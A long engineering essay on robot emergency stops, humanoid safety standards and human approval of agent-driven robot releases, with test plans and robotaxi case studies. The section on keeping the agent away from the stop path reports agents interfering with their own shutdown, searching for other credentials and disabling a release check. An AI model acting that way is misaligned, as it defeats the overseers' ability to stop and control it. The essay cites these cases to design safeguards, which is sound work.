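A shorter timeout reduces the distance a robot travels before it stops, but it also stops robots when the network drops only a few messages. The number of false stops per hour is roughly m(1 − p)pⁿ, where m is the number of heartbeats per hour, p is the share that get lost, and n is the number of consecutive losses that triggers the watchdog.

With 20 heartbeats a second and a 300-millisecond timeout, n, the number of consecutive losses that triggers a stop, is about six. If the network loses 5 per cent of messages at random, a fleet of 40 robots has about one false stop a day. At 10 per cent, it has two or three an hour. With only nine heartbeats a second, two losses in a row exceed the timeout, so even a 1 per cent loss would stop each robot about three times an hour.

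Doubling the timeout to 600 milliseconds would practically eliminate false stops from random losses, but a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel another 0.3 metres before stopping. Real losses come in bursts, though. If a steel rack blocks robot 23's signal for two seconds, the robot will stop with either timeout, and the solution is to add another access point.

How a robot should stop also depends on the robot. In the forum post *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a developer abandoned a program that forced hard stops when the network was poor, after other users pointed out that ros2_control, a common framework for robot controllers, already handles timeouts and that the stop command has to suit the vehicle.

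### Spot sits down first

Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, drops if it loses motor power abruptly, so the company offers two kinds of stop. CUT removes motor power immediately. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to halt and sit down before the power goes off, and the company encourages developers to use it where possible.

Every program registered with the stop service must be checking in with the level "none" before the motors can have power. One program can therefore keep the motors off even if all the others have cleared their stops, which gives much the same protection as a set of stop causes. However, changing the list of registered programs while Spot is walking has the same effect as CUT, so adding a second stop program then makes the robot fall.

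A newer service responds to lost contact in stages. In the example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to return automatically after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Returning towards radio coverage is useful on a remote inspection site, but in the warehouse the robot could walk for ten seconds through aisles where a fleet-wide stop has halted everything else.

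A program can remove such a policy at any time. A developer can also tie a policy to a lease, which is the right to command the robot. The policy then disappears when the robot issues a new lease, so whoever takes over Spot has to set the response to lost contact again.

### A humanoid has to keep working to stand still

Spot can sit down quickly, but a two-legged robot in mid-step has no equally easy option. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study published by Siemens researchers in August 2026, examined a Unitree G1 that carries small cubes between two workstations. A conveyor partly encloses the robot's 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side.

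The cell has one safety function. If anything crosses the curtain or someone presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill. The stop latches in a safety controller beside the cell. To clear it, an operator removes the obstruction or releases the button, then acknowledges the stop on a control panel. As the researchers word it, the function forbids motion until that reset but does not require a separate resume command.

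The stop command travels by PROFIsafe over an industrial wireless network to a program on the robot's ordinary computer, which tells the walking software to halt. The researchers took some of the times below from data sheets or settings and measured the rest.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms |
| Input module passes it on | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
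| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, or the watchdog acts within 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio message arrives in 39 milliseconds. If the message is lost and the watchdog triggers the stop instead, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

That difference affects where the light curtain has to be placed. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a curtain and the hazard as S = K × T + C. K is a person's approach speed (1.6 m/s for walking), T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a body part can reach through the curtain before the curtain reacts. With T at 1.27 seconds, K × T alone is about two metres, which is longer than the short side of the workspace. If the robot were walking towards the curtain, the distance would need to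 be greater.

The researchers also broke the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the safety controller. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials and never fell. At 95 per cent confidence, twelve trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate as high as one stop in five. They left false stops, repeated resets, tolerance of packet loss and stopping distance at different speeds for later work.

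Cutting the power would make the humanoid fall. It must keep balancing even when standing still, so a software fault after a successful stop can still make it fall. Braking too hard can also topple it, and if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot must put that foot down before it can stand still.

The researchers tentatively compare this stop to category 1. But category 1 ends with the power off, so stopping a robot that needs power to stay standing is closer to category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept for an emergency stop.

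No one can yet say how often such a stop fails, either. For comparison, the researchers cite a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The two contactors that cut the power in that system account for 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ of the total. In place of the contactors, the humanoid has a radio link and balancing software, and neither the software nor the computer it runs on has a failure figure. Reliable components elsewhere in the chain can't make up for the missing figures.

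### A standard expected in 2028

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks created when they move around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. By June 2026, a committee draft of the new standard had gone out for consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, and Mint reports that the ISO panel expects to publish by mid-2028. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will follow separately, so warehouses that want to add humanoids to their fleets may have to wait longer for that guidance.

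China's standards take effect sooner, though they mostly cover performance. Its first six national standards for humanoids apply from 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), and include a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, a humanoid travels half as far before a stop command arrives as it would at 1 m/s.

Some humanoids now weigh nearly 90 kilograms. Mint describes how manufacturers are dealing with falls. Neura Robotics says its two-legged robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery low down. Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, which is the easiest of these solutions to verify. Manufacturers say they know of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid, but few of the robots yet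 work near people.

### Taking away authority without cutting power

A stop can also create a hazard through what the robot is doing at the time. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, use the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If someone suspends the robot's permission to operate halfway through, freezing it leaves the patient in the air. They argue that withdrawing a robot's authority and physically stopping it are different acts, and propose six steps:

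1. The robot switches to a restricted mode.
2. It reduces its speed and autonomy.
3. It brings the task to a safe intermediate state, such as setting down the load.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over.
5. If nobody does so in time, it makes a controlled stop.
6. For the gravest events, such as a collision, it may have to cut power at once.

Gill-Lakhowal's Automation World article *Physical AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar case for approved exit states. An action can be safe but unauthorised, so losing permission isn't the same as a fault or a hazard. If the agent's mission expires while robot 17 has a shelf half raised in the warehouse, lowering the shelf is a better exit than holding it there overnight.

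The rule "finish safely, then stop" is harder to remember and test than "stop", and it lets a robot keep moving after it has lost permission to move. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as finished. A misled agent could claim to be in the middle of a delicate task, and the code for finishing safely is longer than the code for stopping, so it has more places for a fault.

*ARC-2* doesn't remove these worries. Eide and Holt, whose company develops governance tools, set no time limits for the steps, report no tests, and leave open whether the withdrawal needs a safety rating. They are also unclear about collisions. In one passage, a collision starts the six-step process, which begins with slowing down, but step six allows for an immediate power cut. Cutting power to a humanoid would make it fall on whoever it had hit.

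The proposal is sound for withdrawn authority if it never affects the emergency stop. When the worker presses the button, robot 17 must stop in the way its designers fixed beforehand, whatever its task. When the server merely revokes a mission, the robot may carry out one exit from a short approved list. The safety PLC enforces a limit on that exit, such as five seconds and half a metre. The agent should not influence which exit applies. If the robot reaches the limit before it finishes the exit, it stops where it is.

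Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authority at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. He also wants a record of how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors and who had approved the exit. The timing should be random because testers who choose the moment tend to pick an easy one, such as when the shelf is already on the floor.

### From one robot to forty

The Darmstadt test used one handset and one receiver, up to 12 metres apart. Forty handsets, one for each robot, would send at least 800 messages a second on each short-range link and about 360 on LoRa, and they would interfere with one another. The humanoid stayed within range of a single access point, so it avoided switching between access points, which the Siemens researchers consider the main source of radio delay. It could therefore use a shorter watchdog timeout than warehouse robots, which switch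 all day.

A fleet-wide stop also takes as long as its slowest robot. If one message in a hundred takes longer than 100 milliseconds, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of 40 robots gets its message late. The chance of a missed stop also grows with the size of the fleet. Even if all thousand switchings in one setting succeeded, the true failure rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, one in nine stops of a 40-robot fleet would miss at least one robot, which would then depend on its watchdog to stop.

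Small tests are much better at revealing how a stop can fail than at showing that failures are rare. One robotic rubbish bin that kept driving after it went out of range was enough to justify a watchdog on every motor controller. To find out how often robot 17 stops too late, the warehouse has to trigger stops at random during working shifts, in every aisle and with full loads, and time how long the wheels take to stop.

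## How human approval works in agent-driven robot control and how to test it

Robot 17's stopping time can be measured with a timer, but a person has to check the aisle before the robot moves again. When an agent plans the work, its program has to ask a person whether the robot can move, wait for the answer and pass it on unchanged.

### Where approval belongs

A stop should never wait for approval. If a supervisor takes 20 seconds to answer a prompt, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 20 metres before it begins to brake.

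Release from an emergency stop always needs approval, because neither the agent nor the fleet server can know whether the danger has passed.

A few other actions are hazardous enough to need approval. Under RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations*, the machine's risk assessment determines which ones. In the warehouse, they might include raising a shelf above head height, or driving with part of the scanner's field switched off to dock at a conveyor.

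The list of actions that need human approval has to be short. One example configuration from RCAN requires approval for driving faster than half a metre per second near people. In a warehouse where people may be in any aisle, 40 robots doing 20 jobs an hour each would generate 800 requests an hour under this rule, or one every four and a half seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check the aisle each time. Scanners and speed limits have to make routine driving safe, because they work without anyone's attention.

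RCAN gives local safety checks priority over every remote command, so a resume command still fails if the scanner detects someone, even if a human has approved it.

### An agent that stops robots needlessly

Suppose the agent misreads camera images and stops robots 200 times a week because of shadows and empty boxes. One possible fix is to require the agent to get human approval before each stop.

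If harm is 10,000 times worse than delay, as in the earlier illustration, the agent's halts are worth obeying as long as more than one in 10,000 is justified, so even 999 false alarms in every 1,000 halts would be acceptable.

That calculation doesn't account for people clearing false stops with less care each time. A contributor to *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, a discussion among robot developers, says that if nobody has measured how often a safety gate blocks harmless actions, the operator usually finds out during a demonstration and switches the gate off.

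The remedy is to restrict how a stop is released. A halt ordered by the agent is only a pause, so the agent may end it itself if the reason was traffic. If the agent reported a possible danger to someone, the robot adds that report to its open stop causes, and only a person may remove it. An agent running late on a job could give "traffic" as the reason to avoid needing a person's approval, but the floor would then be no less safe than if the agent had never paused the robot.

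The supervisor should record how many of the reported dangers were real. If hardly any were, a person can take the agent out of service and let the fleet server assign jobs by fixed rules until someone repairs the agent. The buttons and scanners keep working meanwhile, and no stop has to wait for an answer.

### One release, step by step

The worker has pressed the button on robot 17, helped the colleague up, released the button and pressed Restart. The robot reports that it is ready and that its latest stop was number 42.

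1. The agent calls its "resume robot" tool. The tool sends nothing to the robot. It writes a request that names the robot, the stop and the first movement the robot would make.
2. The agent's program saves its state and halts.
3. A separate approval program gets the robot's position and open stop causes from the robot itself, along with live pictures of the aisle. It shows them to a person next to the requested movement.
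4. The person checks the aisle, then signs or refuses. Neither the agent nor its program can use the signing key.
5. The robot checks the signature, the signer's rights, the expiry time, the stop number and its own start-up value. It also checks that nobody has used the approval before, that no stop cause is open and that the scanner's field is empty. If any check fails, it stays where it is.

The approval program has to be separate from the agent because an agent's summary, such as "aisle clear, job 40 minutes late", encourages the person to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem in software. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from that model so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

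*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signature format that would suit step 4. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and its examples are bank transfers, not robots. A program writes out the action in a fixed form and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The approver signs the hash together with an expiry time and a single-use random number. The signing device must show the approver the same action that it hashes. The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters, which counts only as the agent's claim.

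Unless an approval is bound to a specific request, it can be applied to others. A supervisor who says "get aisle C moving again" may mean only robot 17, but the agent might also release robot 23, which has a technician behind it. The signed request should therefore cover one robot, one stop and one first movement. If the server replaces the command after the request is signed, the fingerprints no longer match and the robot stays still.

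Schrock's example approval is valid for 15 minutes, which may suit a payment. A robot needs a much shorter limit, as well as the check of its surroundings in step 5, because an aisle can fill with people in seconds.

### What LangGraph runs again

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, provides the halt in step 2. A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes. When a node calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves the program's state and waits, with no time limit, until someone supplies an answer, which `interrupt()` then returns.

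But the program doesn't continue from the line where it halted. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns that the whole node runs again from the top. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a development team reported finding duplicate lines in its logs for this reason. On a robot, the repetition can defeat the stop counter:

```
function resume_node(robot):
    n = latest_stop(robot)
    answer = interrupt("Resume " + robot + " after stop " + n + "?")
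    if answer: send_resume(robot, stop = n)
```

The supervisor sees "Resume robot 17 after stop 42?" and checks the cameras. Before the supervisor answers, another worker presses the emergency-stop button, which triggers stop 43, and then resets the button. The supervisor then answers yes for stop 42. The node starts again, reads 43 from the robot, immediately receives the supervisor's yes and sends a resume command for stop 43. The robot accepts the command because 43 is its latest stop, although nobody approved resuming after that stop.

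If an earlier node reads the stop number, LangGraph saves 42 with the rest of the state, and the robot rejects the outdated resume command. The signature gives stronger protection because it covers the number the supervisor saw, whatever the program does afterwards. LangChain recommends checking outside conditions again after a long wait. For a robot, that means checking the aisle again but keeping the stop number from the original question.

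Another trap is that the function halts the program by raising an exception, which programs normally use to signal errors. Like the early return in permissive mode, a general error handler looks like ordinary code but can skip a safeguard. If a developer has wrapped the call in one, the handler catches the exception, LangGraph never halts, and the program may go straight on to the resume.

If one node contains two approval questions, LangGraph matches the answers to them by order. Suppose the first question is "Assign job 512?" and the second is "Resume robot 17?". If a condition skips the first question when the node runs again, LangGraph applies the yes for job 512 to the second question, and the robot resumes.

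LangGraph passes on whatever answer it receives unless the developer specifies a type that it can validate. If the code then uses a test like `if answer`, a supervisor who types "no" would start the robot, because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

When another system handles the approval, LangChain recommends that the program treat the returned value only as a sign that the operator has come back, then look up the decision in that system. This suits robots well because a faulty answer in the agent's program then can't release anything without a signed approval.

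### RCAN's approval messages

Under RCAN's *AI Accountability*, a robot that receives a command on its approval list holds the command and sends a PENDING_AUTH message with the command's ID, the type of action, a readable description and a time limit. The robot then waits for an AUTHORIZE message from an owner or a creator, which is the higher role. If that person approves, the robot carries out the command and logs both messages. If the person refuses, the robot drops the command.

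In version 1.2 of RCAN, AUTHORIZE contains only the command's ID and the word "approve" or "deny". The ID links the answer to one command, but nothing ensures that the description on the screen matches what the robot would do. A faulty program could describe a trip to the charger when the pending command is to drive down aisle C. Adding a fingerprint of the command to both messages would close this gap.

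It is also unclear whether the approval list can cover a resume. The list applies to commands, but RCAN's *Message Format* places "resume" in the safety message, alongside "estop", so a robot might execute a resume without checking the list.

Because approving a release requires the owner role, a shift supervisor who can approve one can also change the robot's configuration, and so could empty the approval list stored there. RCAN's guidance on safety integrity calls only for an operator, a lower role. A role that can only approve releases would suit a warehouse better than either.

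Approval requests may fail between systems that use different versions of RCAN. The message table for version 2.1 includes PENDING_AUTH but not AUTHORIZE, and the table for versions 1.5 and 1.6 in RCAN's reference has neither. Message type 10 means PENDING_AUTH in version 2.1 but training data in version 1.6, so a supervisor whose console follows the older table would not see the approval request.

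RCAN's developers claim that this exchange satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act, but two messages can't show that the person understood what was happening in the aisle.

### Proof that someone is standing there

RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody* recommends that anyone who clears an emergency stop prove that they are near the robot. The robot issues a token that is valid for 300 seconds and for one clear. An operator can make the token compulsory. A person can obtain one in three ways:

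- By scanning a one-time QR code on the robot's display. A colleague could photograph the code and send it to a supervisor in an office.
- By Bluetooth, with signal strength as a rough measure of distance, typically less than five metres. The person could be in the next aisle, behind a shelf.
- By ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distance to within about 30 centimetres. This is the hardest to fool from a distance, but it doesn't detect whether a rack blocks the view.

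All three show that a device was near the robot, but not that anyone looked. They also don't ensure that the person is in a safe place, as a properly placed reset button does. Someone standing two metres in front of robot 17 could get a token and then be hit when the robot resumes. A display with a changing code would give more useful proof if it were mounted at the end of the aisle, where the whole aisle is visible.

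RCAN's overview also describes a PHYSICAL_PRESENCE message, though neither message table lists it. The message is based on camera or proximity data, and a robot could require it before some approvals.

A robot that commands another robot on a person's behalf must attach a chain of signatures leading back to that person. Each signature is valid for an hour by default and covers a general right, such as control. The chain shows that the person authorised the sender to command robots, but it can't replace an approval, because the person may have signed it long before anyone pressed the button.

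### Silence

A supervisor may not answer an approval request because they are busy, the network is down or their phone battery is flat. They may also have run to help someone, or be the person who is hurt. An emergency makes several of these more likely, so the lack of a reply after an emergency stop is, if anything, a reason to keep the robot still.

RCAN's guidance on safety integrity follows this reasoning and requires confirmation before an action goes ahead. This contradicts a setting elsewhere in the protocol that lets a robot proceed when the time limit expires. A warehouse should remove that setting from the software rather than leave it at "block", because someone could later change it.

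LangGraph waits indefinitely for human approval, so it never treats a missing response as approval, but it will also accept an approval that arrives nine hours late. The signed approval therefore has to include an expiry time that the robot can check.

The robot can stay still without being left unattended. In another Internet draft, Sato proposes that the controlling program freeze the agent's session while a request is open and send the request to a list of people in order. If the supervisor doesn't respond, the request goes to the shift manager. If nobody responds, robot 17 stays in the aisle until morning and some work doesn't get done.

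### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would show how careful they are, but Anthropic doesn't report it. The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't show this, because attentive and inattentive supervisors can have the same rate. Suppose five requests in 100 are dangerous and two supervisors each refuse seven. An attentive supervisor might refuse all five dangerous requests and two harmless ones. An inattentive supervisor might refuse seven at random and, on average, approve between four and five of the dangerous ones.

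It does report this figure for the model that replaces the human approver in auto mode. The model blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. It let through 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approving model had recognised the danger but wrongly treated an earlier instruction as consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This kind of error is a reason to bind each approval to one action. Anthropic also advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems, which would include a robot with people around it. A model could still be useful for refusing plainly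 bad requests before they reach the supervisor, as long as it can't approve any.

The results for software only partly apply to robots. A programmer using Claude Code set the task, can read the whole command and can often undo the result. A warehouse supervisor may not know why the robot was in that aisle, has to check something beyond the text of the request, and can't undo an injury. Robots should produce far fewer requests, which ought to help people stay alert, but checking each one takes more effort, so approving without looking saves more effort too. Since most emergency stops also end without injury, supervisors can form the same habit of approving without checking, though nobody can infer how quickly from the Claude Code results.

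### One supervisor and forty robots

Time pressure can make a careful supervisor careless. If λ requests arrive per hour and each takes s hours to check, the supervisor is busy for a share ρ = λs of the time. If requests arrive at random and the checks vary randomly in length, a request waits on average

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

before the supervisor starts on it. The table assumes an average of three minutes per check, including the walk.

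| Requests per hour from 40 robots | Supervisor's time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |

At 18 requests an hour, each robot needs a release only about every two hours, but the wait is already an unworkable 27 minutes. If the supervisor cuts each check to one minute by not walking to the aisle, the wait drops to 26 seconds, so every waiting robot is a reason to skip the walk. An outage can leave many robots waiting at once, which makes waits longer than this formula predicts.

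The time limit on an approval request has to give the supervisor time to reach the robot. With the 30-second limit in RCAN's example configuration, a request would expire while the supervisor was still walking there. If the robot were also set to proceed on expiry, it would start moving as the supervisor arrived.

The worker who has just pressed Restart is often the best person to approve the robot's release, because they are in the aisle, can see whether it is clear and have only one robot to think about. They can step out of the robot's path and approve the release on a handset, so the supervisor only has to handle stops that began remotely.

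### Rules that a model drafts and code enforces

The robot's last check of its surroundings can cover more than whether the scanner field is empty. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write such a check, which then runs without the model.

During design, they instructed the model to act as a senior safety engineer, interpret ISO 13849-1 and identify the quantities that a stopping rule needs. The result was a minimum distance between robot and person:

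d ≥ v × T + 1.5b

Here v is the highest speed at which the robot and a person can approach each other, T is the time from camera image to decision, and b is the robot's braking distance. While the robot works, ordinary code measures d and compares it with the limit. If a person is too close, the code triggers a category 1 stop without any input from the language model.

The code runs on two inexpensive computer boards. Each board detects people and decides independently, and monitors the other's power supply and heartbeat. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, a decision took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and 57.66 milliseconds at most. The researchers also introduced faults.

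| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2 s | 1.2 s |

The long delay for a failed sensor is meant to avoid false alarms, and the other board has to protect people in the meantime. The slowest decision that Huang and colleagues measured took 57.66 milliseconds, but slower ones may be possible. They didn't report how often the system fails to detect a person, which matters more than a few milliseconds. They describe the design as a path towards PL d and don't claim certification.

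Their formula also shows why an engineer has to review such rules. Suppose robot 17 moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², so it stops in one second, after half a metre. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With T at 0.058 seconds, the rule requires 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.5, or about 0.9 metres. But the person walks another 1.6 metres while the robot brakes, so the true minimum is about 2.25 metres. The shortfall would be smaller for a robot arm that stops quickly.

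An engineer can find this gap on paper and correct it once, and the code will then apply the corrected rule every time. Nobody could check a language model's judgement that way if it decided each case afresh. AuthGuard-R likewise uses fixed rules to judge a model's proposals. A model could also suggest entries for a warehouse's list of hazardous actions, provided that the person responsible for the risk assessment decides which to adopt.

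### Keeping the agent away from the stop path

Tests have found that language-model agents, including one controlling a robot, sometimes interfere with their own shutdown. Google DeepMind researchers replied that ambiguous instructions explain the case they studied. The cause matters for how people train and instruct agents, but under either explanation the agent must have no write access to the stop path, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can keep a robot moving just as one that is trying to avoid shutdown can.

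In the warehouse, the agent may send robot 17 a pause command like any other sender. It must not be able to change the stop program, its settings, its list of open causes or the keys that sign approvals, so these belong on a separate computer, under an account the agent can't use. Giving the agent write access to LangGraph's saved state is also risky, since it could record an approval of its own request. The robot would still reject the resume command, because the forged approval would have no valid signature.

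An agent's ordinary eagerness to finish a job is enough to justify these limits. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent met a login error and searched the system for other credentials. Another failed a check before a software release and tried again with the check turned off. An agent whose resume command is refused could try a supervisor's key in the same way if it had access to one. OpenCastor's documentation likewise places enforcement in a gateway or the robot's runtime and states that the computer hosting the agent "is not the safety boundary".

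### A test plan for approvals

Each test starts with robot 17 ready after stop 42 and an unanswered request. The testers keep people out of the aisle and use a dummy where the test needs a person.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Ignores the request | The robot stays still, the request expires and the next person on the list gets a new one |
| Late answer | Signs after the expiry time | The robot rejects the approval and the program has to make a new request |
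| Forged approval | Signs with an unknown key, then with the agent's own key | The robot rejects both and alerts the supervisor |
| Altered approval | Changes the robot, stop number or movement after the signature | The robot rejects it |
| Repeated approval | Sends a used approval again after a new stop, and again after restarting the robot | The robot rejects it both times |
| Program restarted | Kills and restarts the agent's program while it waits | The robot stays still, and one approval produces at most one release |
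| Scene changed | Puts the dummy in front of the robot after the signature | The robot stays still and the approval is void |
| Operators disagree | Has one person approve and another refuse, in both orders | The refusal wins, and the robot halts if it has already started |
| Permissive mode | Switches the mode while the request is waiting | The robot stays still, the request is void and a new one still goes to a person |

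The restart test needs several runs because the result can depend on when the program crashes. The tester should kill the program before it saves its state, while it waits for approval, after the person signs, and after it sends the resume command but before logging it. In the last case, the program may send the same command again when it restarts, so the robot has to recognise the duplicate.

In the changed-scene test, the tester should also place a dummy hand under the shelf beside the robot, where the scanner can't detect it. The robot will probably move. The risk assessment should include this result, which also limits how long an approval may last, because only the approval's expiry protects someone who reaches in after the supervisor has looked.

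A refusal overrides an approval because the person who refused may have seen something the other missed. In Schrock's draft, a refusal permanently ends that request. The agent could still submit a new request that reaches a different supervisor, so the approval program should show every earlier refusal alongside it. It would also help to have a limit like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which stops the agent and calls for a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

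These tests cover the software. To test the supervisors, the approval program can occasionally show a request with a picture of someone's foot sticking out from behind a shelf, then discard the request whatever the answer. If a supervisor refuses 18 of 20 such requests, their true refusal rate is probably between 70 and 97 per cent. The warehouse should compare refusal rates in quiet and busy hours and use the results to improve the screen or reduce the load. If it uses them to punish individuals, supervisors will protect themselves by refusing everything, and someone will soon ask for a way to bypass their approval.

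## What accidents and fleet outages show

Like the warehouse's robots, robotaxis drive among people with nobody at the controls and rely on remote staff when they get stuck, and a hundred of them can stop at once. Robotaxis use public roads, so police, regulators and courts keep records of what goes wrong.

### Stopped for a twentieth of a second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

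Cruise (2024) later filed two investigations with California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, gives this sequence:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at about 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
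| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about six metres further on |

Exponent traces the second movement to two errors. First, the software misjudged where the car had been hit. It relied on the object's last tracked position before the impact, but the woman was so close to the bumper that the car's laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, stretched towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop.

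The second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software searched for a better place to stop. If the software had identified the impact correctly or the map had been accurate, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

In choosing its response, the software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. It drove on even though it already assumed it might have hit someone, so recognising the woman as a pedestrian would not have helped.

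Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. The car did what its designers had specified for a side impact, so it would have passed a test against the specification.

### What a release rule would have required

If the car had kept a set of open stop causes, as proposed for robot 17, the collision would have added a cause, and the car would have stayed still until a person cleared that cause. Even if the software had then misidentified the side of the impact, the car would not have hurt anyone further.

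Cruise chose a narrower remedy. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 units of its driverless software, describes an update to the program that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise says the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update corrects this mistake, but the car's software still controls whether it moves.

Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have pushed Cruise's engineers towards having cars pull over quickly. But waiting for a person would have caused little delay, because remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that such a brief wait is justified however much the public dislikes blocked roads.

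A remote operator might still have misjudged the situation. One operator saw the woman land on the bonnet, yet Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". The first clip the car sent was three seconds long and showed only the impact. Emergency responders arrived eight minutes after the crash and had to ask remote staff over the car's intercom to keep it where it was. So after contact with a person, the stop should be cleared only once someone beside the vehicle has looked underneath it, and not on a remote view alone.

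The same error could happen in a warehouse. A robot like the MiR250 resumes by itself two seconds after its scanner field clears, and the field also clears if the person in it has gone under the robot. If the robot detects a bump or a sudden load on its motors just before or during a protective stop, the stop should therefore latch until a person at the robot resets it.

### A record that ended at the first stop

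On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver (California DMV, 2023). It suspended Cruise's deployment permit the same day (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV gave two reasons: the car had moved with a person under it, and Cruise had not disclosed that movement when it met officials the day after the crash.

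Accounts differ on what officials saw at the meeting. The department says the video ended at the first stop and that another agency later told it about the second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff played the full 45-second video, or tried to, and that a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. A forensic review couldn't establish which video was shown. But Quinn Emanuel also found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings, and that nobody pointed it out to the regulators.

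The first two written reports that Cruise sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Part of the confusion began with the recordings, because the 14-second clip that reached Cruise within minutes covered the collision but ended before the car pulled over. A recording that ends at the stop will miss a bad release. Robot 17 should keep recording from shortly before the stop until some time after it next moves, however long that takes.

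Cruise also kept its other cars on the road after the crash. They ran the same software, so any of them could have made the same mistake, but the chief executive considered the crash an extremely rare event. Driverless operation ended in California with the suspension and elsewhere two days later. Koopman thinks Cruise should have stood the fleet down at once. That also seems right when a robot moves while its stop should be holding. The supervisor should stop every robot with the same software version until someone knows the cause, because they would all share any software fault.

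### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Stopping a fleet has its own dangers, as Waymo, another robotaxi company, found on 20 December 2025. A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the gridlock.

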